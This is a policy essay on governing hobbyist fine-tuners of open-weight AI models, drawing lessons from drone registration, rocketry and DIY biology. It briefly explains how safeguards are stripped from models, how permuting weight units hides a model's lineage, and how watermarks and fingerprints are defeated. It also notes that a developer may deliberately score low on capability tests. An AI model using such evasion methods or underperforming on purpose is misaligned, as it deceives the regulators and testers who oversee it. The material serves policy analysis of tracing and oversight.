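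### Thresholds based on tested capability

Following the example of biosafety levels, regulators could base duties on what a model can do. They could require extra precautions for any model that passes a test of planning cyberattacks, for example, however much compute it took to train. Özcan and colleagues similarly propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show that it is safe.

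Existing laws apply this idea to AI developers. California requires large developers to define the capabilities at which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Each developer chooses its own thresholds, as if each rocket-motor company decided which motors counted as high-power. One strength of the law is that a developer can't dismiss a dangerous answer just because a rival's model gives it too. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could get in similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is also a large general-purpose AI model.

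The EU can also classify a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The provider of a model above that threshold can argue that it is less capable than expected at that scale, but the European Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to exempt it. This is the right approach for open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

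Test scores are less exact than a count of operations. Suppose the threshold is 60 percent on a 1,000-question test and a model's true ability is 59 percent. The standard error is √(0.59 × 0.41 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so the model has roughly a one-in-four chance of scoring 60 percent or higher. A regulator could use more questions or retest models near the threshold, but the result would still depend on how hard the tester worked to get the model's best performance, and a developer that wants a low score has little reason to try hard.

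A hobbyist also can't test a model until she has at least partly trained it, whereas she can weigh a rocket while she builds it. That training costs little for a model that fits on a gaming card. Finding a suitable test may be harder, because publishing detailed questions about weapons could help people who intend harm, and keeping the questions secret would stop hobbyists from checking their own work. Testers could run secret questions for them, but a volunteer service would struggle to test thousands of models.

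A more basic problem is that removing safeguards adds no ability for a test to detect, so a typical uncensored model would pass a legal test of only what a hobbyist had added. A test of the finished model's total ability would fail every version of a dangerous model, including one tuned only for better Korean. Neither test would separate the hobbyists who increase the danger from those who don't.

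Dividing the duties would avoid most of this problem. The developer would test the original model with its safeguards removed, and would be responsible for what strangers could do with it in that state. A hobbyist would have to test her version only if she had trained it on a subject such as hacking or virology, or merged in a model trained on one, and then only for added ability. Most fine-tuners would have nothing to test, and no one would have to count operations.

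This would leave a gap if the developer released a dangerous model anyway, because uncensored copies would still spread. The rule would also depend on hobbyists' honesty, because a reviewer who receives only the finished weights can't tell what text the model was trained on, whereas a launch officer can weigh a rocket.

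## Registration and tracing

Rules that depend on people's honesty work better if someone can find the person who broke them. If a witness reads a car's number plate, the police can look it up in the register to find the owner's name and address, though they still have to establish who was driving. This fails if the plate is missing, if nobody reads it in time, or if the police can't search the register. All of these problems have occurred under American drone rules, and a model file has no equivalent of a number plate.

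### Drone registration and *Taylor v. Huerta*

In December 2015 the FAA ordered owners of small drones, including hobbyists, to register online. They had to give their names and addresses, pay $5 and mark each aircraft with an FAA-issued number. Anyone who failed to register risked fines and up to three years in prison.

John Taylor, who flew model aircraft from his home near Washington, challenged the rule and argued the case himself. In *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta* (2017), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck the rule down for hobbyists because the 2012 aviation law had barred the FAA from making any rule about model aircraft. The FAA had argued that an older statute already required owners to register every aircraft, and that it had only stopped making an exception for models. The judges replied that the agency had never before read the statute that way.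 They accepted that registration might improve safety, but said they had to follow the ban unless Congress changed it.

Congress restored the registration rule within months, in section 1092(d) of a defence act. Until then, the FAA kept applying it to hobbyists outside the 2012 exemption, and the court refused to hold the agency in contempt for this, as Garland later noted. The 2017 decision concerned only the FAA's powers, so it did not decide whether such a register invades hobbyists' privacy.

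By May 2022 the register held 865,505 drones, 538,172 of them recreational, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* (2022). But people can read the number on a drone only from close up, so registration alone mostly helps after a drone has landed or crashed. A hobbyist may also use one number for all her drones, in which case it identifies her but not the particular drone.

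### What a drone broadcasts

Remote ID turns the number plate into a radio signal. The FAA (2021) rule gives flyers three ways to comply.

| | Built-in Remote ID | Add-on module | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The drone's serial number, or a session ID that gives more privacy | The module's serial number | No signal |
| Drone | Position, altitude and speed | Position, altitude and speed | No signal |
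| Pilot | Current position of the controls | Take-off point | No signal |
| Emergency status | Yes | No | No signal |
| Where the drone may fly | Wherever other rules allow | The same, but always in the pilot's sight | At an exempt site, in the pilot's sight |

The drone sends the signal from take-off until shutdown. The signal uses frequencies that ordinary phones can receive, so anyone within about a mile can read it with an app. The app shows the drone's location and either the pilot's location or the take-off point, but not the pilot's name. Under the 2021 rule, only the FAA can match the number with the register, and it may give the owner's details to the police when the FAA's own enforcement work requires it.

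An officer trying to stop a dangerous flight may not need the pilot's name, because the drone's signal shows where the pilot is. A broadcast module is less useful for this because it gives only the take-off point, which the pilot may have left.

The FAA first proposed that drones also send the information over the internet to private companies, which would have stored it. It dropped this requirement from the final rule and said it had no plans to collect the signals itself. The change protects flyers' privacy, but it means nobody can reconstruct a flight afterwards unless someone nearby recorded the signal.

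### Home-built drones and exempt sites

The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) defines a home-built drone as one that an individual built "solely for education or recreation", so a drone built to film weddings for money wouldn't qualify. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) exempts home-built drones from the production rules, which require a manufacturer to give each drone a standard serial number, label it and file a declaration with the FAA. But a builder who wants her drone to count as having built-in Remote ID must follow those rules.

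The exemption covers only building a drone. To fly a home-built drone that weighs more than 0.55 pounds, a hobbyist normally needs an add-on module or an exempt site. The modules were a late concession. According to the FAA, as quoted by AOPA, they let people fly home-built and older drones outside the exempt sites.

An exempt site, formally an FAA-recognized identification area, is a fixed area where people can fly drones without broadcasting a Remote ID signal. Only educational institutions and FAA-recognized community-based organizations can apply for one. According to the FAA, anyone with permission to enter an approved site can fly there. The pilot and drone must both stay inside the boundary, and a drone that has Remote ID must keep broadcasting.

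An official who sees a drone over the site knows which club or school to ask, so the location partly replaces the signal. Independent builders can't apply for a site of their own, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with a club.

The AMA's *FRIA Process Moves to Government Affairs* describes the first approvals as slow and inconsistent but reports that reviews have since become faster. The FAA found other exemptions for clubs that couldn't get a standard site. Approvals normally expire after four years, so clubs will have to renew them.

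### The privacy challenge

Air Force pilot Tyler Brennan and his drone shop, RaceDayQuads, asked the appeals court to strike down Remote ID in a case also known as *RaceDayQuads v. FAA*. Brennan accepted that Remote ID was appropriate for genuine safety concerns, but argued that this rule let the government track flyers constantly without a warrant, violating the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. He argued that it could expose even someone flying low in a fenced private garden.

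The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge in July 2022. The judges reasoned that people who fly drones outdoors generally can't expect to keep the drone's location private, and that the rule doesn't apply indoors or inside a netted enclosure. The rule requires drones to carry a transmitter but doesn't authorise the police to use it to track the people flying them.

The judges also considered how little the signal reveals. It can be picked up only nearby, contains no name, and stops when the flight ends. An FAA survey of more than 15,400 operators found that recreational flyers averaged seven flights and about 94 minutes in the air each month, or roughly 0.2 percent of the month. By contrast, the phone-location records in an earlier Supreme Court case gave the police a nearly complete account of a person's movements.

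Brennan wanted the court to cancel the whole rule, so he had to show that every possible use of it was unlawful. The judges did not rule out a later case by someone who could show that the authorities had used Remote ID to track them continuously or intrude on their home.

### Enforcement and compliance

Flyers had to comply with Remote ID from September 2023, but the FAA enforced the rule leniently until March 16, 2024, according to DroneLife. GAO's *Drones* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the tribal, state and local police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it, and that the FAA had no timetable for giving them quick access to registration details.

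By January 2026 the FAA had built a system that lets authorised users look up a drone's registration and had agreed to give the Department of Homeland Security access. The Justice Department chose not to take part. In March, FAA staff demonstrated an app for police at a conference in Virginia. GAO now counts its recommendation on helping local police as met, although a demonstration is weak evidence that officers use the app.

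Compliance is hard to measure because a radio sensor can't detect a drone that doesn't broadcast. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a university study for the FAA, relied on sensors near airports in places such as Indianapolis and Daytona Beach. The sensors detected flights above 400 feet and others close to airfields, and recorded the path of a drone that hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis. Most flights were so short that officials had little time to intervene.

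*Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) reports that the study's sensors worked reliably only within a mile, and that barely half of registered commercial drones and about a third of recreational ones were broadcasting. These shares are a rough guide to compliance today because they depend on assumptions about drones the sensors couldn't detect, and some of the data predates enforcement.

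A later study for the FAA, the most comprehensive of American drone flights, used 64 monitoring locations and found that DJI had made more than 96 percent of the drones detected. But it largely leaves out home builders, because home-built drones and many first-person-view machines don't broadcast and therefore don't appear in the data (DroneXL, 2026).

Rupprecht Law, the firm of the lawyer who argued Brennan's case, examined registered aircraft from four manufacturers. About 62 percent, or 4,612 aircraft, appeared not to comply, and the firm put the share with add-on modules at 0.39 percent. Those figures imply a sample of only about 7,500 aircraft, a small and possibly unusual part of the register. Still, they suggest that owners seldom buy a module when their drone lacks built-in Remote ID, as most home-built drones do.

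In January 2026 the FAA began requiring legal action in most drone cases. It had previously let many careless but cooperative flyers correct their mistakes without a penalty. A policy published in the Federal Register (2026) that April offers eligible first-time offenders a faster settlement. They receive a smaller fine or a shorter suspension of their pilot certificate if they admit the violation, give up their right to appeal and return the paperwork within ten days of the date the notice was issued. The violation stays on their record, and they can use the policy only once. It excludes cases involving weapons, alcohol, drugs or especially reckless conduct, and will initially apply only in selected places at busy times.

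A lighter penalty for a first offence resembles the penalties Ostrom found in lasting communities. But the FAA sends the penalty notice by courier, and also by email if it has an address, so it must already know who the pilot is. Faster fines won't reach the unidentified owner of a home-built drone that doesn't broadcast its identity.

### Notice of launches and laboratories

Amateur rockets can be traced to the person responsible without a radio signal because that person usually identifies themselves before the launch. Someone planning a high-power launch notifies air traffic control one to three days ahead and is present at the launch site. Giving notice adds little work, since a launch already takes days of preparation. A fine-tuner, however, might start a dozen training runs in a weekend, and nobody could tell if she had failed to report one.

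Most countries keep no register of DIY biologists. Britain instead registers the sites where people genetically modify organisms. Before starting this work, they must assess the risk and notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, of the premises. All but the lowest-risk projects then need a separate notice. The regulator therefore knows which laboratories it can inspect and whom to contact, but it has no list of everyone who works in them.

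British community biology peaked around 2016 and 2017 and then shrank. These duties may have contributed, since the paperwork falls on volunteers with little spare time, but the timing fits poorly. The movement kept growing for two or three years under the current regulations, which date from 2014, and the 2000 regulations they replaced had already required notification. Higher rents, the pandemic and fading interest are also possible causes. A better test would compare labs that had to notify with labs that were exempt because they never modified organisms.

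### What a copied model carries with it

A hobbyist who publishes a model leaves an account name and perhaps a statement of which model she started from. Researchers have also tried to hide marks in a model's weights or in the text it produces. Some of these traces last longer than others.

| Trace | Exact copy posted elsewhere | Fine-tuned, merged or compressed | Used offline |
|---|---|---|---|
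| Hub account | The hub keeps its record, but the file carries no name | The same | The hub learns nothing |
| Declared lineage | Lost unless the copier keeps the model card | Lost unless the next maker repeats it | Others can't see it |
| Similarity to the original weights | Survives | Usually survives | Survives, but outsiders can't test it |
| Text watermark added by software | Lost unless the new user runs the same software | The same | The user can switch it off |
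| Mark trained into the weights | Survives | Often lost | Works only if it has survived and someone sees the output |

Hugging Face asks new users for a username and an email address, so an account may lead only to a pseudonym. Anyone can download a public, ungated model without an account. Accounts can still reveal patterns even when nobody knows who runs them. 10a Labs found that about half of the repackaged uncensored models came from three accounts.

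A hub could copy the FAA's arrangement by showing the public a maker's pseudonym and keeping verified contact details private. This would help the hub reach a maker who accidentally damaged a model's safeguards.

Hugging Face lets makers name the model from which theirs was derived, and uses the answers to draw family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on the site and found that licences tended to become more permissive from a model to its derivatives, often in breach of the original terms. Makers may therefore name the parent model and still ignore its licence terms.

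A false declaration can be easier to detect than a missing one. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately should resemble each other only by chance, while a fine-tuned model stays close to its original. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair.

A dishonest maker can defeat a simple subtraction of weights by shuffling a model's internal units. Suppose part of a model computes *V f(Ux)*, where *U* and *V* are grids of weights and *f* acts on each unit separately. If *P* is a grid that reorders the units, then

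*VPᵀ f(PUx) = V f(Ux)*

The model gives exactly the same answers, although most of its weights have moved. Zhu and colleagues devised another test that matches up the units before comparing them, which makes this disguise much less useful.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, used only models' answers to test whether one model was derived from another. Among more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the relationships their test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of those that existed. That accuracy justifies asking a maker for an explanation, but if a hub deleted models on this evidence alone, five to ten of every hundred deletions would be mistakes. The largest models in the study had 4 billion weights, and many hobbyists now run bigger ones.

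Software watermarks text by secretly dividing the vocabulary in half each time it picks a token and slightly favouring one half. In 200 tokens of text without a watermark, about 100 should come from the favoured half, and the chance of 130 or more is below one in 50,000. In a message of only 20 tokens, the chance of 13 or more is about one in eight, so the same proportion is weak evidence of a watermark.

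A company can add such a watermark on its own servers, but people who run a model at home control the software that picks the tokens. Researchers have therefore tried to train the watermark into the weights. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that existing methods were not durable against fine-tuning, merging and compression. Hobbyists routinely do all three without meaning to hide anything.

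Another kind of mark, called a fingerprint, is a secret question to which a model has learned to give an unusual answer. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and colleagues (2025) defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. Fingerprints may still help a developer recognise its model when nobody has tried to disguise it.

Even a mark that nobody could remove would identify only the model, which thousands of people might have. To trace a copy to one person, a hub would have to give each downloader a slightly different file and record who received it. Two downloaders could then compare their files to find the differences. People would also lose a simple safety check, because the files would no longer share one hash that confirms they are genuine.

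### Tracing publication without tracing use

Many people choose local models so that nobody else can see what they type. The court's reasons for allowing Remote ID on drones mostly support these users' claim to privacy. A recreational drone flies outdoors for about an hour and a half a month, whereas a therapist might enter confidential notes into a local model every day. Software that reported each use would defeat the purpose of running the model locally, and a personal mark in every output could identify the therapist wherever the text later went.

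Publishing a model is more like flying a drone outdoors, because the maker chooses to put it in front of strangers. A hub could reasonably require verified contact details from people who publish models trained on biological or hacking data, but it would need clear rules about when it would disclose them. It would have little reason to require the same from someone who publishes erotic fiction models and doesn't want an employer to know. Some makers would still move to sites that don't require contact details, where testers might find them harder to reach.

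Hubs can also use lineage records to improve safety without knowing anyone's name. If a tester finds a dangerous fault in an original model, the hub can message the accounts that posted its declared derivatives and put a warning on each model's page. Someone who downloaded a copy months ago will see the warning only if they return to the page.

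## Cooperation and conflict with the authorities

Officials who trace a hobbyist can offer advice, invite the hobbyist to a meeting or search their home. The FBI raided amateur biologists' basements before it began inviting them to conferences, while Canada's public health agency invited them to conferences from the start. The American rocketry associations had worked with fire officials for decades but spent nine years in court against the agency that regulated their fuel.

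### The FBI and American DIY biologists

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the FBI began to worry that an amateur biologist might make a biological weapon in a home laboratory. Mehlman and colleagues report that agents raided basement laboratories in 2004 and 2008 on suspicion that they held dangerous chemicals. The best-known investigation of the period began in May 2004, when Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, called emergency services after his wife died in her sleep. The responders noticed the laboratory equipment he used in his art, and the FBI searched the house for evidence of bioterrorism. His bacteria were harmless, but prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had obtained them. A judge dismissed the case in 2008.

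In 2006 the FBI set up a Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate. Edward You, a supervisory special agent, led its outreach programme for synthetic biology. From 2009 the FBI sent observers to DIY biology meetings and laboratories, and to the hacker convention DefCon. It also organised yearly conferences with safety training and sponsored iGEM, the student competition. Some community labs now tell agents about their events and experiments.

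Both sides had something to gain. Agents can't monitor every home lab, but the regulars at a community lab would probably notice a newcomer who asked how to grow something dangerous, and they now knew whom to call. Organisers could explain an odd-looking project before anyone mistook it for a weapon.

The FBI directorate that offered help also monitored the community, so a biologist who described her project to a friendly agent was giving information to the police. In 2010, DIYbio co-founder Jason Bobe joked that 30 percent of the people on the group's mailing list were spammers and 70 percent were law-enforcement officials. Others joked that the movement owed its success to the FBI's support. Relying on the FBI for conferences is awkward for a community that wants to govern itself, because its members may hesitate to criticise the agency.

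The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had more obvious authority over what some amateurs made. In 2017 it declared that selling do-it-yourself gene therapy kits without its approval was illegal. But Mehlman and colleagues point out that FDA inspectors might need a warrant to enter a home, and that the agency couldn't afford to police thousands of tiny operations. By 2023 the FDA had taken no enforcement action against individual experimenters.

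### How Canada, Britain and Germany dealt with DIY biologists

The Public Health Agency of Canada invited DIY biology groups from across the country to summits in 2016 and 2020. One of the eight Canadians Eireiner interviewed thought the agency had noticed a growing number of unregulated labs and wanted to know how much of a threat they posed. At the 2016 summit, the agency asked groups to present their work so that officials could assess them and organisers from distant cities could meet. It also kept in touch with labs outside the summits, offering guidance and relying on the groups to regulate themselves.

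The Canadians spoke more warmly of their regulator than the British or Germans did. One said officials trusted the labs and could tell them apart from Josiah Zayner, the American who injected himself with gene-editing DNA on a livestream in 2017. Another praised the agency mainly for adding no regulations. That is a reason for caution about this evidence, since people tend to like a regulator that leaves them alone. The interviews are good evidence that the summits built trust, but they don't show that the labs became safer.

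One Canadian argued that community labs were too small for illegal activity. Even if that is true, it does not rule out illegal activity by someone at home with a kit.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive answers questions quickly, and one organiser found its guidance on genetic modification far more detailed than any American equivalent. But it takes a "wait-and-see" approach and learns about the DIY biology movement partly from academics who study it. Most of the seven British interviewees had never heard from a regulator and had seen no need to contact one. One lab hosted a policy official who was reviewing the rules around Brexit. The organiser recalled that she left "not scared", and the regulator later said it planned no changes for DIY biology.

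Communication also broke down on the hobbyists' side. Members use the term "zombie spaces" for groups that look active online but rarely reply. Eireiner found dozens of unanswered messages from newcomers on labs' pages and chat channels, and British regulators said groups had sometimes ignored theirs too.

In Germany, state agencies supervise laboratories but are used to dealing with universities and companies. The eight German interviewees had little or no contact with them, though several wanted more and felt responsible for starting it. One asked Eireiner for help finding an official: "I wouldn't know who to contact. Someone? Anyone?" The interviewees had also thought hard about safety, so regulators were missing their advice. Some described in detail how a rogue member might use a community lab to make a weapon, and how to prevent it.

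### The rocketry associations' lawsuit

Most high-power motors burn ammonium perchlorate composite propellant, a rubbery fuel similar to the one in the space shuttle's boosters. The federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) listed it as an explosive. Buyers needed a federal permit and approved storage for any motor holding more than 62.5 grams. That much propellant gives about 125 newton-seconds, enough only for a G motor, so the rule covered almost every high-power flyer.

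The National Association of Rocketry and Tripoli sued ATF in February 2000. Federal law defines an explosive as a material whose "primary or common purpose" is to function by explosion. The associations argued that propellant is meant to burn steadily, and that a motor that explodes has failed. ATF replied that the propellant deflagrates, meaning that it burns fast enough to count as an explosion even without the shock wave of a detonation. The case therefore depended on how fast a material must burn to count as exploding.

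In February 2006 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the associations in *Tripoli Rocketry Association v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives*. The judges found that ATF had no coherent standard for telling deflagration from ordinary burning. They sent the case back to the agency without deciding whether the propellant was an explosive. Later that year ATF again concluded that it was, with a new explanation. In March 2009 a district judge rejected that explanation and struck down the classification, and ATF took the propellant off its list of explosives.

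The rocketry associations could sue on behalf of thousands of flyers, raise money for years of legal work and consult members who understood propellant. A court could also assess their claim, because federal agencies must give reasons for their decisions and anyone with the right equipment can measure how fast propellant burns. Someone challenging an official's judgement that an AI model is too dangerous would have fewer measurements to rely on.

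John Taylor won his drone registration case without an association or a lawyer, but the law he relied on plainly barred the FAA's rule. Congress reversed his victory within months. The rocketeers' victory has lasted, probably in part because fire codes still keep large motors from uncertified buyers, so officials had less to fear from losing the permit system.

### What made cooperation possible

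| Relationship | Contact at the authority | Who could answer for the hobby | Threat of law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI and American DIY biologists | An outreach programme with a named head | Lab organisers, but no body representing members | Searches and prosecution | Regular contact and some lasting suspicion |
| Public Health Agency of Canada | Officials who ran summits and contacted labs | Organisers of individual labs | Power to oversee labs, but no new rules | Trust |
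| Britain's Health and Safety Executive | A contact point that replied quickly | A few labs, some of which didn't answer | Compulsory notices for genetic modification | Little contact and few complaints |
| German state agencies | Often unclear | Willing organisers who didn't know whom to call | Strict rules on laboratories | Little or no contact |
| ATF and the rocketry associations | A known agency | Two national associations | Permits and storage rules | A nine-year lawsuit |

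Cooperation depended on each side having a known contact. Germany had hobbyists who were willing to cooperate but had no obvious official to approach, and some British labs did not reply to officials.

A representative body seems to matter more for settling disputes with the authorities than for starting a conversation with them. Canada's agency managed well by inviting labs one by one, but no single lab could have paid for the rocketry lawsuit or promised that others would keep an agreement. Mehlman and colleagues want DIY biologists to form umbrella organisations to represent their interests.

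A credible legal threat gives people a reason to talk to officials. The FBI's raids created such a threat, as did a possible ban on model rocketry when the National Fire Protection Association invited G. Harry Stine onto its committee. The threat can be mild, as in Canada, but even a strong one isn't enough by itself, as in Germany. Meeting all three conditions doesn't guarantee agreement either, since ATF and the rocketry associations met them and still went to court.

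These are only five relationships, and the evidence on three of them comes from interviews with seven or eight people per country. People who avoid officials may not have been interviewed.

### Six earlier attempts at self-governance

Loke searched more widely for cases in which private groups had coordinated to reduce a technology's dangers with little government involvement, and found few successes. The Center on Long-Term Risk published the study, *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, in 2021. Loke spent an hour or two on each of 20 leads and scored each for similarity to AI development. Six cases were similar enough and had enough information to compare.

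The two most successful cases involved physicists and biologists. In 1939 and 1940, Leo Szilard and other physicists persuaded colleagues to withhold nuclear research that could help Germany. In 1975, after a voluntary pause in some experiments, biologists met at Asilomar, California, to agree on precautions for combining DNA from different organisms. The other cases involved biology journals, synthetic biologists, DNA manufacturers and nanotechnology.

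Loke found that such efforts seemed more likely when the danger was prominent, the government might otherwise step in, the field was small, and gatekeepers and respected scientists supported them. When DNA manufacturers agreed to screen orders, four companies controlled 80 percent of the market, and large drug companies that bought from the manufacturers pressed them to screen. The threat of regulation was a large motive at Asilomar but seems to have played no part in Szilard's campaign. The evidence from the hobbies is similarly mixed, since the threat helped but varied a great deal in strength.

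According to Loke, cases are rare mostly because powerful technologies with both civilian and military uses are rare, and governments developed many of them. That is less discouraging than if private groups had often tried self-governance and failed. The method also made cases look rarer, because Loke searched for distinct episodes and acknowledges that this probably missed industries where self-governance grew gradually, as it did in rocketry. The study included only cases in which somebody had tried, so it can't show whether the same conditions were missing where nobody did. Loke warns that the sample is small and draws heavily on biotechnology, and that the scores are subjective.

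Governments usually wrote communities' own rules into law or policy afterwards. The National Institutes of Health made the Asilomar recommendations a condition of its research funding. Official guidance on DNA screening followed the companies' own standards but was weaker. A community that writes good rules early may therefore influence the law, but it can't count on the government to keep the strictest parts.

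Hobbyist fine-tuners are poor candidates by Loke's criteria because they are numerous and scattered, and many of those on r/LocalLLaMA see little danger in what they do. But Hugging Face is a powerful gatekeeper for them, and the threat of regulation had become much more credible by late 2026.

### Proposals to license, block and promote models

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on advanced AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have outsiders evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

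| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Meeting federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent organisations | A government licence |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal standard, though the government could block a dangerous model |

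All three focus on developers, which suits open-weight models because a regulator can still stop a release before anyone downloads the file. Timing is a weakness of the SAFE AI Act because, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. That delay is more than twice the UK AI Security Institute's longest recent estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking.

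Representative Sara Jacobs presented the SAFE AI Act as a rejection of self-regulation. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," she said (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her point holds for the chemical companies in Responsible Care, but hobby rocketry is more complicated, because its associations do much of the policing under fire codes that states enforce. Her co-sponsor Don Beyer said they were still seeking comments on the text, which gave anyone a chance to explain how the bill would affect hobbyists.

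Congress could also decide whether states may pass AI laws stronger than federal ones. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators worked in September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

Other proposals would help open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights, partly because developers who want a model they can modify increasingly start with a Chinese one. Governments can promote open models and still block dangerous ones if testing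 comes before release. But developers may publish fewer models if they can't predict which will pass.

Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) observes that many AI rules still treat open and closed models alike. The EU, however, exempts some open-source developers from certain duties. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard among developers for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

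The White House has relied on a voluntary scheme. Its June 2026 order created no compulsory licence, and Just Security argues that one would have needed authority from Congress. In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for the most advanced models but kept it private. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls it voluntary in name only. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still couldn't tell which models it covered. Hobbyists, who were outside the talks, had no text to comment on. By contrast, the FAA published its 1961 rocket proposal, heard the objections and withdrew it.

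### The free-speech argument

A law that required a licence to publish weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Two encryption cases give the challengers some support. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was speech and that the government's licensing rules for exporting it were unlawful. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code.

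Supporters of open models can argue that a model file is also something people publish so that others can study and improve it. But programmers write source code partly for people to read, and nobody can understand a model's ideas by reading its billions of weights. A court might therefore protect the algorithm behind a model and a paper explaining it, but not the weights. Even if the weights had some protection, a court might still uphold a licensing law that had clear criteria and allowed prompt appeals to a court.

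The distinction matters to hobbyists because much of what they share is ordinary writing. A tutorial on fine-tuning would have a stronger claim to protection than the model weights it helps someone produce. A law could restrict some weights and still leave instructions for changing weights freely available.

### Export controls

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a closed Anthropic model released days earlier. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that a tip from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards had apparently prompted the ban. The article also criticised the government for using export law without formal tests or agreed limits.

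The ban could take effect because Anthropic ran the model and could cut off its users. Export controls are much weaker against open-weight models. American export rules generally exempt information that is already public, and even a rule without that exemption couldn't recall a file from computers abroad. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The obvious one is advanced chips, because a developer needs thousands of them to train a leading model. Hobbyists usually need no hardware beyond a gaming card.

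An essay in Just Security argues that export controls can gain time but can't determine who leads in AI, partly because open releases and fine-tuning communities spread new methods around the world. This spread also limits what any one country can achieve by regulating its own hobbyists, since they can build on a model from China and publish the result on a site in Europe.

### Industry lobbying and the hobbyists' voice

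On July 24, 2026, 32 companies and industry groups published a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they argued that open weights increase competition, let organisations control their own data and give defenders tools to respond to AI-assisted attacks. They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

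Within days the letter had 77 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic or Amazon, ComplexDiscovery reported. By August 3 more than 270 organisations had signed, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). In December another trade group, the Business Software Alliance, made a similar appeal to lawmakers (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

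The companies disagree less than their signatures suggest. OpenAI signed the letter, but in September it also asked Congress to require testing before advanced models are deployed (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting to ban open weights. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, written by a supporter of open models, reports that he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and wanted compulsory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

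In October Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control (The Brussels Times, *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law*, 2026). In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objected that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release.

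Hobbyists benefit when companies defend open weights, but they can't rely on those companies to represent them. Nvidia sells chips, and Hugging Face, which also signed the letter, has to protect its site. Both want capable models to remain available, but their other interests could differ from those of someone who makes horror fiction models at home. A hub might accept compulsory identity checks on uploaders if that spared it from liability, and a developer might support a law that made hobbyists responsible for whatever a modified model did.

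The r/LocalLLaMA moderators run a popular forum, but nobody elected them to negotiate, and many of its users hold opposing views or only visit once. An association of fine-tuners could begin small, as the Tripoli Rocketry Association did with about eighteen members, and claim to speak only for its members. That would limit its influence, but it could tell lawmakers how a proposed duty would work on a home computer. It would also need to stay active and responsive, for example by paying one person to answer its messages.

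### Which agency would answer

A hobbyist who discovers that a popular open model gives dangerous biological advice after harmless fine-tuning has no obvious official to tell. She can write to the developer, which may be in another country, or report the model to the hub that hosts it. The FBI would take a report of a planned attack, but she has found a fault in the model and doesn't know whether anyone has misused it.

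The best American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is already part of the Commerce Department. It tests advanced models before release by voluntary agreement, and Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes compulsory approval. CAISI has no law-enforcement role, and it has the technical knowledge to reproduce a fault and contacts at the companies that could fix it.

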